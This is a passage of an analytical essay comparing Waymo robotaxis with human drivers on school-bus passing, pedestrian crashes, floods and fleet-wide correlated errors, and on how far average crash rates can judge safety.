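School buses allow the closest comparison. In a one-day survey in 2026, 101,334 bus drivers in 40 states recorded 56,024 illegal passes, according to *School Buses Are Back*, a page from Washington State's education office (OSPI). School Bus Fleet's *2026 NASDPTS Survey* (2026) puts the total for the school year at 38.4 million.

That is about 0.55 passes per bus per day. If Austin's 519 buses were typical, human drivers would pass them illegally about 290 times each school day. Waymo's cars did so about 1.5 times a week in autumn 2025, or roughly one pass in every 1,000. Their share of the traffic was similar, at about one mile in 700. They drove about 20.5 million miles in Austin between January 2025 and June 2026, or 14 million a year, while people drove about 9.4 billion miles on the area's non-freeway roads in 2024.

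This estimate is very rough. Waymo's mileage that autumn was probably below its 18-month average, which would make its record worse than it looks. But the school district covers only part of the urban area, and cameras catch passes that a busy bus driver misses, both of which would make its record better. Still, Waymo's fleet, which had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, seems to have passed school buses about as often as they did.

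The causes differ, though. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Survey reveals widespread illegal passing of school buses nationwide* cites a federal study in which most drivers knew they had to stop on a two-lane road. In School Transportation News, Michael Hout, who studies visual attention at New Mexico State University, describes drivers who "look but fail to see". He also warns that the survey is incomplete, because bus drivers do the counting and nobody records the drivers who stop.

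The Tempe and Cruise crashes both involved human failures. In Tempe, Uber's operator was looking at her phone. In the Cruise crash, the Nissan's driver fled, though drivers know to stop after hitting someone. Waymo's cars had seven pedestrian injury crashes against an expected 93, which suggests that they do far better than human drivers overall. However, about three-quarters of pedestrians killed on American roads die after dark, and Waymo does not separate night crashes from day crashes and cannot adjust its benchmark for the time of day.

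More than half of American flood drownings happen when someone drives into the water, according to federal safety campaigns. Most of those drivers presumably knew that deep water is dangerous, but they may have misjudged its depth, followed another car, or wanted to get home. No robotaxi passenger is known to have drowned, but the cars have had few known encounters with deep water, and several of those happened while the cars were empty. Nobody counts the people who see a flooded road and turn back, so it is impossible to say how many drivers would have stopped where the San Antonio car went in.

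Human drivers also kill dozens of police officers, firefighters, paramedics and tow-truck workers at American roadsides in a typical year. The published accounts of robotaxis at emergency scenes describe obstruction and confusion, but no responder being hit. IIHS president David Harkey notes in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that people "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". A drowsy driver can drift into a parked fire engine even though they would have understood the scene if awake.

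### One driver's mistake and a fleet's

If 100 people approach the same flooded underpass and each has a 5% chance of driving in, five will do so on average, and in almost every storm the number will be between one and nine. Now suppose that 100 robotaxis run the same program, which misjudges one flood in 20. The average is still five per storm, but in 19 storms out of 20 no car drives in, and in the other all 100 do, which would overwhelm rescue crews who could cope with five stranded cars.

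Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes, because each car approaches from its own angle and in its own light. Still, seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area on one day in May 2026. People also copy each other's errors, though rarely beyond one street. Five human drivers passed the same Austin school bus as the Waymo car in January, and one driver often follows another through a flood.

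Human drivers improve slowly. Illegal passes of school buses fell by about 2.3% in the latest survey, and at that pace they would take 30 years to halve. Waymo can update its whole fleet in days, though its school bus fix did not end the violations.

The crash record is also a weak predictor of how safe the next software release will be, because Waymo pools the miles from all its releases to have enough crashes to compare. At four million miles a week, a release that doubled the rate of injury crashes would add two or three a week, which Waymo should notice fairly soon. But serious crashes have occurred only about once every 90 million miles, or once every five months at that pace, so a doubling of their rate could go unnoticed for years.

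### Is commonsense the right yardstick?

Junction and single-vehicle crashes account for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided. Many of these crashes happen because a person runs a red light, looks away or drives too fast, and a machine can avoid those errors without understanding much about the world. An automated car can therefore be much safer than people on average and still fail in scenes that a child would understand. Human drivers have commonsense but can ignore it, as the drownings show.

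Judging by the averages, replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars would very probably reduce injuries on the streets where those cars now operate. But averages can't determine what a company owes to the people its cars put at risk. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes an argument that a drug company cannot escape the rules on trials by pointing out that patients would die of cancer anyway. He finds the arguments on both sides compelling. Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below the human one does not by itself make a deployment "safe".

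Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the human record. He wants the public to judge the cars on millions of miles, not on "a single viral video" (quoted in Smart Cities Dive). He is right about injury rates, because one video can't show how often something happens. But a video of a robotaxi passing a school bus may reveal a fault in thousands of cars, rather than just the behavior of one human driver.
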